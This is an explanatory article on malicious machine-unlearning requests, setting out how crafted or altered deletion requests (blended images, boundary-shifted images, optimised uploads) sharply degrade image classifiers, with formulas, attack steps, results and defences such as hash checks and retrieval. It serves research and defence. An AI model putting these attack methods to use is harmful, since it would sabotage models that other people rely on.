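# Malicious unlearning requests: how erasing benign-looking data can degrade a trained model

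## What a deletion request asks of a trained model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain training records. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy. Laws in the European Union, California and elsewhere give people a right to have data about themselves deleted, and a model trained on that data can still reveal it after the stored copy is deleted. But fulfilling a deletion request also alters a model that other people use, and an attacker can exploit that. A user may find a set of records whose removal makes the model worse for everyone else, either by contributing records to the training data or by choosing among those already in it. These records can be correctly labelled, useful in training and identical to the service's stored copies.

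### How a record leaves its mark

A classifier takes an input such as a photograph and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written together as θ. Training starts from random values. The training program feeds the model a record z, meaning an input with its correct label, and computes the loss ℓ(z, θ), a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. It then computes the gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ), which gives, for every parameter, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. Finally it moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

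θ ← θ − τ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The learning rate τ, a small constant, sets the length of the step. In practice the program handles a batch of perhaps 32 records at a time and goes through the whole dataset many times. Each pass is called an epoch.

Deleting the file that held z changes none of these parameters. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain that a record's influence is hard to remove partly because each update starts from parameters that all earlier updates shaped. A record that enters early therefore affects every later step, including the steps on other people's data. Training is also partly random. Programs shuffle records into random batches, parallel computations finish in an unpredictable order, and many different parameter settings fit the same data about equally well. Two runs on identical data can therefore produce different models, so comparing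 the parameters of a model trained with a record and one trained without it cannot isolate that record's contribution.

Information that remains in a model's parameters after a record is deleted can leak. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, worry about two known attacks. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data, and model inversion reconstructs what a typical member of a class looks like. One of their examples is a model that predicts bankruptcy risk. Someone who establishes that a person's record was used to train it could learn about that person's bankruptcy history, even if the company has since removed the record from its database.

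### The right to erasure, in law and in practice

The best-known legal basis for a deletion request is Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles a person to obtain from the controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), lists six grounds for invoking this right and five exceptions that let a controller refuse. One of the grounds is withdrawal of consent, where the controller has no other legal basis for using the data. This ground is convenient for an attacker who volunteered the data, because the contributor alone decides when to withdraw consent.

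Organisations have trouble even with ordinary deletion. During 2025, 32 supervisory authorities examined how controllers handle erasure, and 764 controllers answered their questionnaire. The EDPB rated overall compliance "average". Recurring problems included missing internal procedures and uncertainty over how to erase personal data from back-ups.

Whether Article 17 covers a trained model's parameters is less settled. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, read the regulation as covering data derived from personal information inside learning models. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, still discuss only how the right "might apply" to such models.

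Accounts of current practice conflict as well. Cianfarani and Cohen call unlearning methods "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments" and treat deletion from a released model's parameters as something people may one day be able to request. Shafi K.P., Nicolazzo and colleagues, in *How secure is forgetting?*, a survey in the journal *Neurocomputing*, state that companies have widely adopted unlearning methods that lack formal guarantees, but they give no example or source. Cianfarani and Cohen's caution better fits the state of the techniques, at least for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature to the middle of 2026 and finds no family of methods whose results match a model retrained without the data. Companies could still use methods that don't meet this standard,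 so the finding doesn't establish what they do in practice.

There is clear demand for erasure. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite the millions of requests that Google Search received within five years to remove web addresses from its results. However, removing a link from a search index does not require unlearning.

### What counts as having forgotten

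A deletion request splits the training data D into a forget set F, which contains the records to be unlearned, and a retain set R, which contains all the others. The surest way to comply is to discard the model and train a new one on R from random parameters. Because F has no influence on the new model, researchers judge other unlearning methods by how closely their results match the retrained model.

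Because training is random, the comparison concerns the range of models that a procedure tends to produce. If A is the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure, exact unlearning requires that

U(A(D), D, F) has the same probability distribution as A(R).

Warnecke and colleagues use a looser condition called certified unlearning. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set must lie between e^−ε and e^ε times the probability that retraining does, where ε is a small number fixed in advance. With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by about 10%. Their proofs hold for models whose loss has a single lowest point, such as logistic regression, and they report experiments instead for deep neural networks.

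Neither condition guarantees that the model will still be accurate. If F contained information that R lacks, a retrained model will be less accurate even though the unlearning succeeded. Some of the accuracy a model loses after a deletion therefore comes from having less data, and some may come from error that an approximate method adds. Attackers aim for over-unlearning, a loss of accuracy on other data beyond what an ordinary deletion request of the same size causes. Ma and colleagues measure it by unlearning an ordinary user's records, separately unlearning the attacker's, and comparing the accuracy of the two resulting models on the same test data.

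### Retraining only what the record touched

Retraining in full is simple but takes a lot of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation with SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training. The service divides its training data into separate shards and trains one model on each, with no exchange between the models. It answers a query by combining the predictions of all the models, in the simplest version by majority vote. When a deletion request arrives, only the model whose shard contained the record needs retraining. The service also feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves the parameters before adding each slice, so retraining can resume from the last state saved before the record was added. If there are 20 shards of 50 slices each, and the record is in the 30th slice of its shard, the service retrains one model from that slice onward and leaves the other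 19 unchanged.

With that arrangement, Bourtoule and colleagues processed 8 deletion requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, 4.63 times as fast as by full retraining, and 18 requests on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, they processed 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 percentage points. Each model in the scheme learns from a small part of the data, which lowers accuracy on hard tasks. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss to about 2 points.

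The savings also disappear as requests accumulate. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with 20 shards, about 150 deleted records are enough to affect all of them. If those records are distributed at random, the chance that any shard is unaffected is below 1 per cent. Cianfarani and Cohen cite a proof by Gupta and colleagues that SISA's guarantee fails when people can observe the updated models before deciding what to delete next.

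### Four ways to approximate retraining

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model's parameters to imitate retraining with less computation. Four such methods recur in research on malicious requests. Let g(F) be the sum of the gradients ∇ℓ(z, θ) over every record z in the forget set F, computed at the trained model's parameters θ, and let θ′ be the parameters after unlearning.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the training step:

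θ′ = θ + τ g(F)

The unlearning update changes the model's parameters to raise the loss on the records to be deleted, a loss that training had lowered. Ma and colleagues call this the negative gradient method. Shankar and colleagues describe it as starting a new path rather than retracing the one training took, and say it leaves much of the model's internal representation of the data in place.

Warnecke and colleagues had a somewhat different task in mind when they devised their first-order update. They wanted to correct parts of records, for instance to replace a credit card number in a training text with random digits. Their update therefore involves a second set F̃, which contains the same records with the sensitive content altered:

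θ′ = θ − τ [g(F̃) − g(F)]

The step lowers the loss on the altered records and raises it on the originals. If the service wants to remove the records entirely, F̃ is empty and the rule becomes gradient ascent. In both cases, too small a τ leaves the data in the model and too large a τ damages the model, so Warnecke and colleagues calibrate τ against a measure of how much the model still retains.

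Their second-order update does without τ:

θ′ = θ − H⁻¹ [g(F̃) − g(F)]

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse shortens the step in directions where the loss curves sharply, because small movements there would worsen the model's fit to the data as a whole. It lengthens the step where the loss is nearly flat.

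A model with one parameter shows what the Hessian contributes. Suppose the model guesses a single number θ with loss ½(θ − z)², and the training records are 2, 4 and 12. Training settles on their average, θ = 6, and retraining without the 12 would give 3. The gradient on the forgotten record is 6 − 12 = −6, so gradient ascent reaches 3 if τ = 0.5. With τ = 1 it reaches 0, below every record in the data, and neither the model nor the forgotten record indicates which value of τ is right. In the second-order update, each of the three records adds 1 to the Hessian, so H = 3, the step is −6/3, and the result is 4. This is still not 3, but the formula gives a reasonable step without a hand-picked τ, and the step's relative error shrinks as the dataset grows.

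The Hessian is hard to work with in real networks because it has p² entries for a model with p parameters. For the 3.3-million-parameter language model that Warnecke and colleagues tested, that is about 11 trillion entries. They approximated the inverse rather than computing it exactly, which let them complete the update in under 30 seconds but weakened the theoretical guarantees.

Amnesiac unlearning, which Graves and colleagues introduced, relies on bookkeeping. During training the service records which records appeared in which batch, along with the change Δ_b that each batch b made to the parameters. To forget F, it adds up the changes from every batch that contained a record in F and subtracts the total:

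θ′ = θ − Σ Δ_b

The result differs from that of retraining, as Graves and colleagues acknowledge. Undoing the middle of three successive batches leaves the last batch's update in place, even though that update was computed from parameters the middle batch had changed. The discrepancy is small when few batches are undone, but after many the model needs some further training to recover. Keeping the records also takes a lot of storage, though Graves and colleagues expect this to cost less than retraining in most cases.

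The methods differ in how much they use the retained data. Gradient ascent and the first-order update are forget-only, meaning they use the model, the forget set and any altered copies, but nothing from R. The second-order update uses R through the Hessian, which the service can compute in advance and store if the model is small. Amnesiac unlearning uses no retained records when the request arrives, but if a training batch of 32 contained one record from the forget set, the change it subtracts also includes what the model learned from the 31 retained records.

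A service could repair collateral damage by briefly training the model on R after each deletion. Ma and colleagues exclude this repair from their experiments. They argue that reusing other people's data at every request raises privacy concerns and would let attackers overload the service with requests. This assumption matters for their results because a forget-only method can't check its step against retained data.

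### What an attacker can do with a request

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) classify attackers by role in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*. Some people contribute training data, some submit deletion requests, and some only query the model. One person can do all three, and attackers who combine more roles tend to have stronger attacks available.

An attacker who can only submit deletion requests may still be able to alter the data when making a request, if the service asks users to upload what they want forgotten. Ma and colleagues describe an attack of this type by Hu and colleagues, who modified images until they crossed the model's decision boundary (the dividing line between one label and another) and then asked the service to unlearn the modified versions. An attacker who also contributes training data can prepare earlier. In the attack that Ma and colleagues propose,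 the user supplies specially made records, lets the model benefit from them, and later asks the service to delete them. Cianfarani and Cohen consider people who fabricate nothing and only choose which genuine records to withdraw and in what order.

| Attacker's option | Before training | At the deletion request | Records match the stored data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter data at request time | No special preparation | Submits changed copies of training records | No |
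| Prepare data before training | Contributes records made for the purpose | Requests deletion of those same records | Yes |
| Choose among genuine records | No special preparation | Selects which records to delete, and in what order | Yes |

These attacks do their harm later than ordinary data poisoning. Liu and colleagues define poisoning as injecting malicious data into a training set to corrupt the model. The attacker may want to lower overall accuracy, cause errors on particular inputs, or plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers misbehaviour whenever it appears in an input. The corruption is complete when training ends, and removing the poisoned records is a natural remedy. In the attack by Ma and colleagues, the records improve the model while they stay in the training data, and removing them does the damage. Liu and colleagues also describe a hybrid attack, in which contributors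 supply poisoned records along with others that mask their effect, then request deletion of the masking records. The model is poisoned from the start, but its users notice nothing until the service grants the request.

People can choose which genuine records to delete without bad intent. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a guild of romance authors whose members vote to withdraw their novels from a language model together. They relate this to the data strike, in which people deliberately withhold their data from a technology company to gain leverage over it. Most evaluations of unlearning methods would miss the effect of such a withdrawal, because they often draw the forget set at random from the training data, whereas real requesters act on grievances and other reasons, sometimes together with friends. To find the worst case, Cianfarani and Cohen assume a requester who wants to degrade the model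 as much as possible.

The evidence for these dangers is experimental. Ma and colleagues designed their attack around a cloud service that sells predictions, and they consider it practical for an insider who wants to harm a business, but they carried it out on public image datasets with models they had trained themselves. Cianfarani and Cohen also ran laboratory experiments on computer-vision tasks. The results show what a deletion request can do to a model under stated conditions, but not how often anyone has tried such an attack on a commercial model.

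## Deletion requests for altered copies of training data

Some services no longer hold the data their models were trained on, so they can unlearn only what users send them. A user who uploads a changed copy of a record controls part of the computation, because the unlearning step uses the gradient computed on that copy and the service has no original to compare it with.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, studied a setting in which a company trains an image classifier and hands it to a cloud provider, which sells predictions and handles deletion requests. The provider has a test set but no training data, partly because contributors may not want it to store their images. Contributors have black-box access, meaning they can send the model an image and see the probability it assigns to each class, but cannot see its parameters or design. The provider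 may look over the uploaded images and check that each label agrees with the model's prediction, so an attacker needs altered images that look normal and carry a plausible label.

In most of the experiments, the provider used Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update, with random-noise images as the altered copies.

### Mixing in a second class

The simpler of their two attacks blends photographs. If x is an airplane picture that the user contributed and x_b is a picture of a cat, the user uploads

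x′ = (1 − r) x + r x_b

where r is the cat's share of the mixture. The user labels x′ with whatever the model predicts for it. Unlearning x′ should then remove some of what the model has learned about cats as well as airplanes.

Hu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, using a small VGG network, a common image-recognition design. A request to delete 400 airplane pictures, each blended half-and-half with a cat, left accuracy on cats 1.4 percentage points lower than an ordinary request for the same 400 airplanes did. With 2,000 pictures, the gap was 8.1 points. Blending in birds, horses or ships at a share of 30% lowered accuracy on those classes by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Accuracy on the added class did not fall on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, or on STL-10, which has larger images and far fewer of them.

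They conclude that blending works only on simple tasks and is unreliable even there, but they judge it only by its effect on the added class. Although blending is a poor way to harm a chosen class, it was effective at lowering the model's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy across all ten classes was 73.2% after requests to delete 400 blended images and 65.0% after requests to delete 2,000, compared with 79.3% and 78.7% after ordinary requests. A loss of 8.1 points on cats explains less than 1 point of the overall fall, so most of the damage was to other classes.

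### Moving images to the decision boundary

The other attack changes individual pixel values until the image lies close to the model's decision boundary. It borrows a method from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. The user searches for an altered image x′ that makes the following sum small:

‖x − x′‖² + c f(x′)

The first term is the squared distance from the original image, which keeps the change hard to see. The function f decreases as the probability of some other label approaches that of the correct one, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

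Without the parameters, the user cannot calculate how f depends on each pixel value and has to estimate it from queries. The user raises the j-th value by a small amount h, queries the model again, and divides the change in f by h:

g_j ≈ [f(x′ + h e_j) − f(x′)] / h

Here e_j is a vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so estimating all of them once takes more than 3,000 queries. The search can update a few values at a time, but the attack would still be slow or expensive if the provider limits or charges for queries.

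As the image moves toward the boundary, the user keeps either the last version that the model labels correctly or the first that it gets wrong. The correctly labeled version has the advantage of passing the label check under its true label. The alterations were small. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, 50 altered images averaged about 0.97 against their originals.

Hu and colleagues explain the harm by analogy with information theory. They regard images near the boundary as more informative because the model is least certain about them, so they expect removing these images to take more information from the model. The loss function offers a more direct explanation. Classifiers usually train on the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's score for that label has size 1 − p. If the model recognises an airplane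 with 99% confidence, the size is 0.01. If the user alters the picture until the confidence falls to 50%, the size is 0.5, or 50 times as large. The resulting change to the model's weights also depends on the rest of the network.

The direction of the unlearning step also matters, because it lowers the probability of "airplane" around each uploaded image. When the images lie at the edge of the airplane region, the boundary moves inward, and ordinary airplanes that were safely inside it can end up outside. Retraining would not have this effect, because the model never learned from the altered images.

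Test accuracy over all classes fell as follows, in per cent. The images all came from one class, and the larger number in each pair is half of that class's training images.

| Dataset | Images submitted | Before any request | After ordinary request | Images short of the boundary | Images across the boundary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 79.8 | 78.7 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
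| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| STL-10 | 40 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| STL-10 | 200 | 56.6 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 32.8 |

Unlearning the 400 altered CIFAR-10 images, equal in number to 1% of the training data, reduced the model's accuracy on airplanes to about 29.5%, while unlearning the same number of unaltered images left it at 81.7%. With 2,000 altered images, the model recognised only about 2% of airplanes. Airplanes make up a tenth of the test set and account for roughly 7 of the 12 points of overall accuracy lost with 2,000 images, so the other nine classes must have lost accuracy too.

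The CIFAR-100 rows look harmless for a similar reason. Each class is only 1% of the test set, so a model could stop recognising a whole class with little change in its average accuracy. In a related experiment, the user submitted 200 apple images altered to steer them towards the sweet pepper class. The original model had recognised 71 of the 100 test apples. After an ordinary request it still recognised 54 of these, but after the attack it recognised between 2 and 5 and labelled more than 40 as sweet peppers. A provider that monitors only overall accuracy would probably miss this damage.

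Steering also worked on CIFAR-10. The user altered 2,000 airplane images to move them towards the boundary with cats. Of the 878 test airplanes that the original model had classified correctly, the damaged model classified 378 as cats when the uploaded images stopped short of the boundary and 247 when they crossed it. After an ordinary deletion request, the number was 5. An attacker can therefore influence which mistakes the model makes, at least if they hold half of a class's training images.

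The extra loss of accuracy varied considerably with the class, network and dataset. When the user submitted 400 birds, horses or ships instead of airplanes, it was between 2 and 5 points. On a ResNet, another common network design, it was 2.5 points for images short of the boundary and 1.1 for images across it. Hu and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may be more vulnerable, since the VGG network was both more accurate and more badly damaged than the ResNet. But their test of depth suggests the opposite, because a deeper VGG network was less accurate than the original after an ordinary request (73.3% against 79.3%) and lost more to the attack. There is also no explanation for the results on STL-10, where images short of the boundary had almost no effect and images across it reduced accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

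The choice of unlearning method made the clearest difference. In one set of tests, where the provider gave the uploaded images random wrong labels and briefly trained the model on them, the attack lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 2 on the other datasets. Hu and colleagues think the random labels spoil the information the attacker added. They do not recommend the method as a defence, because traces of the original data can remain in the model's parameters.

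### When the forget set was never in the training set

Unlearning is defined for a forget set drawn from the training data, but an unlearning program will usually accept any file in the right format. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that exploits this gap and illustrates it with a linear classifier whose unlearning rule is exact.

In that classifier, each record is a long vector x of random numbers with a label y of +1 or −1. Training adds up the products yx into a single vector w. The classifier labels a new input +1 if it points broadly the same way as w, and −1 if it points broadly the opposite way. To forget a record, the service subtracts its yx from w. For a genuine record, this gives the same w as retraining without it.

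Now suppose the user uploads x + δ instead of x. The service subtracts yx, as it should, but also subtracts yδ, which was never in the sum. Let w_R be the sum over the retained records. The user can choose every δ so that yδ points along w_R and has length ε. After m such records the service is left with

w_R (1 − mε / ‖w_R‖)

Once mε exceeds the length of w_R, the classifier points the wrong way and misclassifies the retained records. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so if each record has length about 1, the length of w_R is roughly the square root of the number of retained records. With 10,000 training records and alterations of length ε = 0.1, about 1,000 uploads are enough. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of uploads required grows in proportion to √n/ε for n training records. A million records would require about 10,000 uploads, which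 is 1% of the data rather than 10%.

The proof assumes that the inputs have more dimensions than the square of the number of records, so these counts don't predict what would happen with an image classifier. But the rule gives exactly the same result as retraining for every honest request, and it fails only because the service applies it to records the model never trained on.

### Searching for the most damaging request

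For neural networks, Huang and colleagues treat the choice of upload as an optimisation problem. Let X be the uploaded images, U(θ, X) the parameters after the service unlearns them, and L_R the loss on the retained data. The attacker looks for the X that maximises

L_R(U(θ, X))

This attacker calculates the damage and keeps altering the images to increase it, whereas Hu and colleagues' attacker moves each image to the boundary and relies on that to cause damage.

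In the one-parameter model from the previous section, gradient ascent on the record 12 with τ = 0.5 moved the estimate from 6 to 3, the average of the retained records 2 and 4. If the user uploads 20 in place of 12, the same step moves the estimate to −1. The total loss on the retained records is then 17 instead of 1, even though the service followed its procedure correctly.

In a network with millions of parameters, the attacker needs to know how every pixel affects the eventual loss. An attacker with white-box access, who can see the parameters, can calculate this by the chain rule. For one step of gradient ascent, write θ′ for the updated parameters and g(x) for the gradient ∇ℓ on an uploaded image x. Then

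∂L_R(θ′)/∂x = τ [∂g(x)/∂x]ᵀ ∇L_R(θ′)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that raises the retained loss fastest. The factor in square brackets describes how the unlearning step would change if each pixel changed. Their product shows which pixel changes would make the step more damaging. The attacker starts from genuine training images, adjusts the pixels slightly in the more damaging direction, simulates the unlearning again, and repeats. On one data-centre graphics processor, 1,000 repetitions took about 72 seconds for CIFAR-10 and between 13 and 30 minutes for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

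An attacker without access to the model's parameters can estimate the gradient from trials. The attacker adds a random pattern Δ to the current images and computes the retained loss after unlearning, then subtracts Δ from the same images and repeats the computation. Half the difference between the two losses, multiplied by Δ, estimates the gradient along that pattern. Averaging the estimates from several patterns reduces the noise.

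The attacker needs more than the term "black-box access" suggests. Hu and colleagues' user queries the model about single images, but this attacker needs the loss on other people's data after each trial request. With five patterns per step and 1,000 steps, a setting that Huang and colleagues used when timing the attack, the attacker must make at least 10,000 trial requests. No service would process these for an ordinary user and restore its model after each one, so the attacker would need something close to a private copy of the system.

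### How much accuracy a few images can remove

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a classifier from a 2023 competition on unlearning. Huang and colleagues drew forget sets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 images at random and altered them. They had set the strength of unlearning so that honest requests lowered accuracy on the forgotten images to about the level of unseen images and kept accuracy on the retained images at about 98% or higher.

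The white-box attack reduced test accuracy to as low as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The table below shows the average loss of accuracy on the retained data, in percentage points. In the last column, the attacker altered the images using a substitute network and submitted them to the CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Images submitted | CIFAR-10, parameters known | ImageNet, parameters known | CIFAR-10, through a substitute |
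|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90.7 | 32.0 | 48.4 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 79.6 | 29.4 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 3.6 |

Ten images were enough to ruin the CIFAR-10 classifier. On ImageNet, the results for sets of 10 were erratic. Accuracy fell by as much as 70.6 points, but by less than half that on average. Huang and colleagues suspect that the unlearning algorithm behaves unpredictably when it has so few images to work with. They add that an attacker could try several set sizes and use the most damaging one. The attack can also target one CIFAR-10 class while the others lose less than 10 points.

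The published figures for the black-box attack on CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. The abstract in the 2025 conference proceedings and the first version of the paper both give a test accuracy of 8.5% after the attack, and the text of the first version reports a loss of up to 89.6 points on the retained data. But the detailed results in that version show a maximum loss of 42.06 points on the retained data and 37.96 on unseen images. Ordinary requests left test accuracy at about 88%, so a loss of 37.96 points would leave about 50%. This is roughly half the loss implied by the abstract. The smaller loss is safer to rely on, and is still severe for a request of 10 images.

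The ImageNet figures agree better. The abstract gives 1.3% test accuracy, and the itemised results show losses of up to 86.3 points on unseen images. But success depended heavily on the starting images. With sets of 50, the loss on retained images averaged 55.8 points with a standard deviation of 45.6, so some attempts almost destroyed the model and others did little. Attacks with larger sets were also harder, probably because each image adds more pixel values to adjust.

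### Attacking with partial knowledge

Using a substitute network is more realistic for an outsider. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, altered images to damage it, and submitted them as deletion requests to the competition classifier, whose training details they did not know. Requests to delete ten images reduced the classifier's accuracy by 48.4 points on average and 68.0 at most, without any trial requests to the target. With 100 images, the effect almost vanished. However, the substitute was trained on the same public dataset as the target, and an attacker facing a commercial model would seldom have such a close match.

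The attacker does not need to know which version of gradient ascent the service runs. Huang and colleagues tested the plain method and two variants that also use retained data during unlearning. One variant penalises any rise in loss on that data, and the other penalises departures from the original model's predictions. They prepared sets of 20 CIFAR-10 images to attack each method, then submitted every set to all three. The largest drop in accuracy was between 91 and 95 points in every combination.

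A natural defence is to restrain the unlearning step with a penalty based on retained data. One version penalises loss on that data, and the other penalises changes from the original model's predictions. Both failed at every set size, with maximum accuracy losses of 89 to 94 points on CIFAR-10 and 94 to 97 on ImageNet. One possible reason is that the penalties are weakest when unlearning begins. Training has already brought the retained loss close to its minimum, so the first penalty has little effect, and the predictions have not yet changed, so the second has none. A large first step can damage the model before either penalty becomes strong. These results do not rule out a separate repair phase after unlearning.

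A user can degrade the model without having contributed any training data, because gradient ascent raises the loss on whatever images it is given. Ten images that the black-box method made from random pixels lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 67.1 points, and 10 pictures from CIFAR-100 lowered it by 30.7.

All these experiments used image classifiers. Huang and colleagues attacked only gradient ascent and its variants, and left language models and other families of unlearning methods to future work. The attack may not carry over to those other methods, since Hu and colleagues got weak results against random relabelling.

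Both attacks also require the service to compute its update from the uploaded file. A service that still has its training data can use the upload only to find the stored original, then unlearn the original. The alterations then don't affect the model, although a user can still choose which genuine records to withdraw. A provider without the data would have to recognise altered copies by other means, such as stored fingerprints of the originals. In Huang and colleagues' tests, most such checks missed small alterations unless they also rejected legitimate requests.

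## What a hash check can establish about a deletion request

A provider that does not keep its training data can keep a hash, or short fingerprint, of each record and check deletion requests against these hashes. Ma and colleagues assume this arrangement in the service they attack. The company that trains the model prepares a table of hashes before handing the model over, and the provider rejects any upload whose hash is not in the table. This check stops the altered images described in the previous section, but it also rejects requests from some honest users, and a request that passes can still be harmful.

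### Exact fingerprints

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash completely. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is strong evidence that the uploaded file is identical to the one used in training. Hashes also take up little space. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image occupies 3,072 bytes and its hash occupies 32, so the hashes of all 50,000 training images need 1.6 megabytes, compared with 154 megabytes for the images themselves.

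An altered copy fails the check even if the attacker changed a single pixel by one level of brightness. A genuine photograph that its owner has re-saved also fails. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, discards fine detail to save space, and re-saving can discard more. Huang and colleagues point out that this can happen even at the highest quality setting, 100, and that people commonly use settings of 70 to 80. Someone who contributed a photograph and now has only a compressed copy from a messaging app would fail the check, even though the copy shows the same face.

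To accept re-saved copies of a picture, the provider needs a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. Accepting cryptographic hashes that nearly match won't work, because changing one pixel flips about half the bits, as does replacing the picture with an unrelated one.

### Fingerprints that tolerate re-saving

A perceptual hash is a code computed from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. Average hashing is the simplest kind. It shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares, calculates their average brightness, and writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others. The distance between two pictures is the number of these 64 bits that differ. Re-saving a photograph usually leaves most of the squares on the same side of the average, so the distance is small.

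The provider now has to choose a threshold, the largest distance at which it will accept an upload. Suppose three owners have re-saved their photographs, and the copies are at distances 2, 4 and 6 from the originals. An attacker submits two altered pictures, at distances 1 and 3.

| Threshold | Genuine copies accepted (of 3) | Altered copies accepted (of 2) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
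| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |

The provider needs a threshold of at least 6 to accept all three genuine copies, but any such threshold also admits both altered ones. It can keep out both altered copies only by refusing every owner who has re-saved a picture.

Researchers summarise such a trade-off with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of altered copies that the check rejects against the share of genuine copies that it wrongly rejects. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered copy is further from its original than a randomly chosen genuine copy is from its own. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. In the example, the altered copy is further away in only one of the six possible pairs of an altered and a genuine copy (3 against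 2), so the AUROC is 1/6, or about 0.17.

### How the checks performed on CIFAR images

Huang and colleagues tested such checks on 100 CIFAR images. They made one set of altered copies with no limit on how much the attack could change the pixels. For another set, they set a fixed limit on ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, where δ is the list of those changes. After each step of its search, the attack program reduced any alteration that exceeded the limit. To represent honest users, they saved the original images as JPEG files at several quality settings.

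They then measured how far each copy was from its original in six ways:

- Average hashing compares each small square with the average brightness.
- Difference hashing records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour.
- A method itself named perceptual hashing compares the broad patterns of light and dark and ignores fine detail.
- Wavelet hashing also separates broad patterns from fine detail, using a different mathematical transformation.
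- LPIPS passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses. The provider stores these responses, known as an embedding, in place of a hash.
- Pixel distance is the length of the difference between the two images, so it requires the stored originals.

When the attack could change the images freely, the AUROC was above 0.7 in most cases. When Huang and colleagues limited how much the attack could alter them, the AUROC often fell well below 0.5, meaning that the altered copies were usually closer to the originals than the honest JPEG copies were. LPIPS was highly effective against the unrestricted attack but was the weakest method against the limited one. Keeping the originals and measuring pixel distance did not solve the problem either. They report that the limit made the attack only slightly less damaging.

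A small alteration can do more harm than a larger compression error because the attacker chooses its direction. JPEG errors depend on each picture's content and have no particular relation to the model's weak points. In the linear classifier of the previous section, the attacker's alterations all push the parameters the same way and add up over many uploads, whereas unrelated errors would largely cancel out. A distance measures the size of a change but not its direction.

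If a model's operator responded to an AUROC far below 0.5 by reversing the rule and rejecting copies that are suspiciously close to the original, an attacker could get past the new rule by making the alteration as large as a typical compression error. The larger alteration would also leave more room to do damage.

JPEG compression is also one of the milder changes people make to their pictures. Cropping, rotating or filtering would move genuine copies further from the originals, so a provider that wanted to accept them would need a higher threshold. The test may therefore make the provider's choice look easier than it is in practice.

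### Using the upload only to find the record

A provider that still has its training data can avoid much of this problem. Huang and colleagues propose that it treat the upload as a search query. For an uploaded image x′, the program finds the stored image x_i with the smallest distance

‖x′ − x_i‖

and unlearns x_i instead of x′. In the invented example, each of the five copies would lead the provider back to the stored original it came from, and the attacker's alterations would have no effect.

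If the provider gives contributors a number for each record they supply, they can request deletion by listing those numbers, without uploading the data. Ma and colleagues cite earlier unlearning designs that need only this index, and note that attacks with altered images fail against these designs. Record numbers suit SISA and amnesiac unlearning, because the provider only has to look up the shard or training batches that contained the record, but gradient ascent still needs the image itself.

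Retrieval still requires a maximum distance, because every upload has a closest stored image. If a user submits random pixels and the provider sets no maximum, the search will return someone else's record, and the provider will unlearn it. The maximum can be fairly large, since an altered copy that retrieves the right record does no extra harm, but it must be small enough that one person's picture does not retrieve another's.

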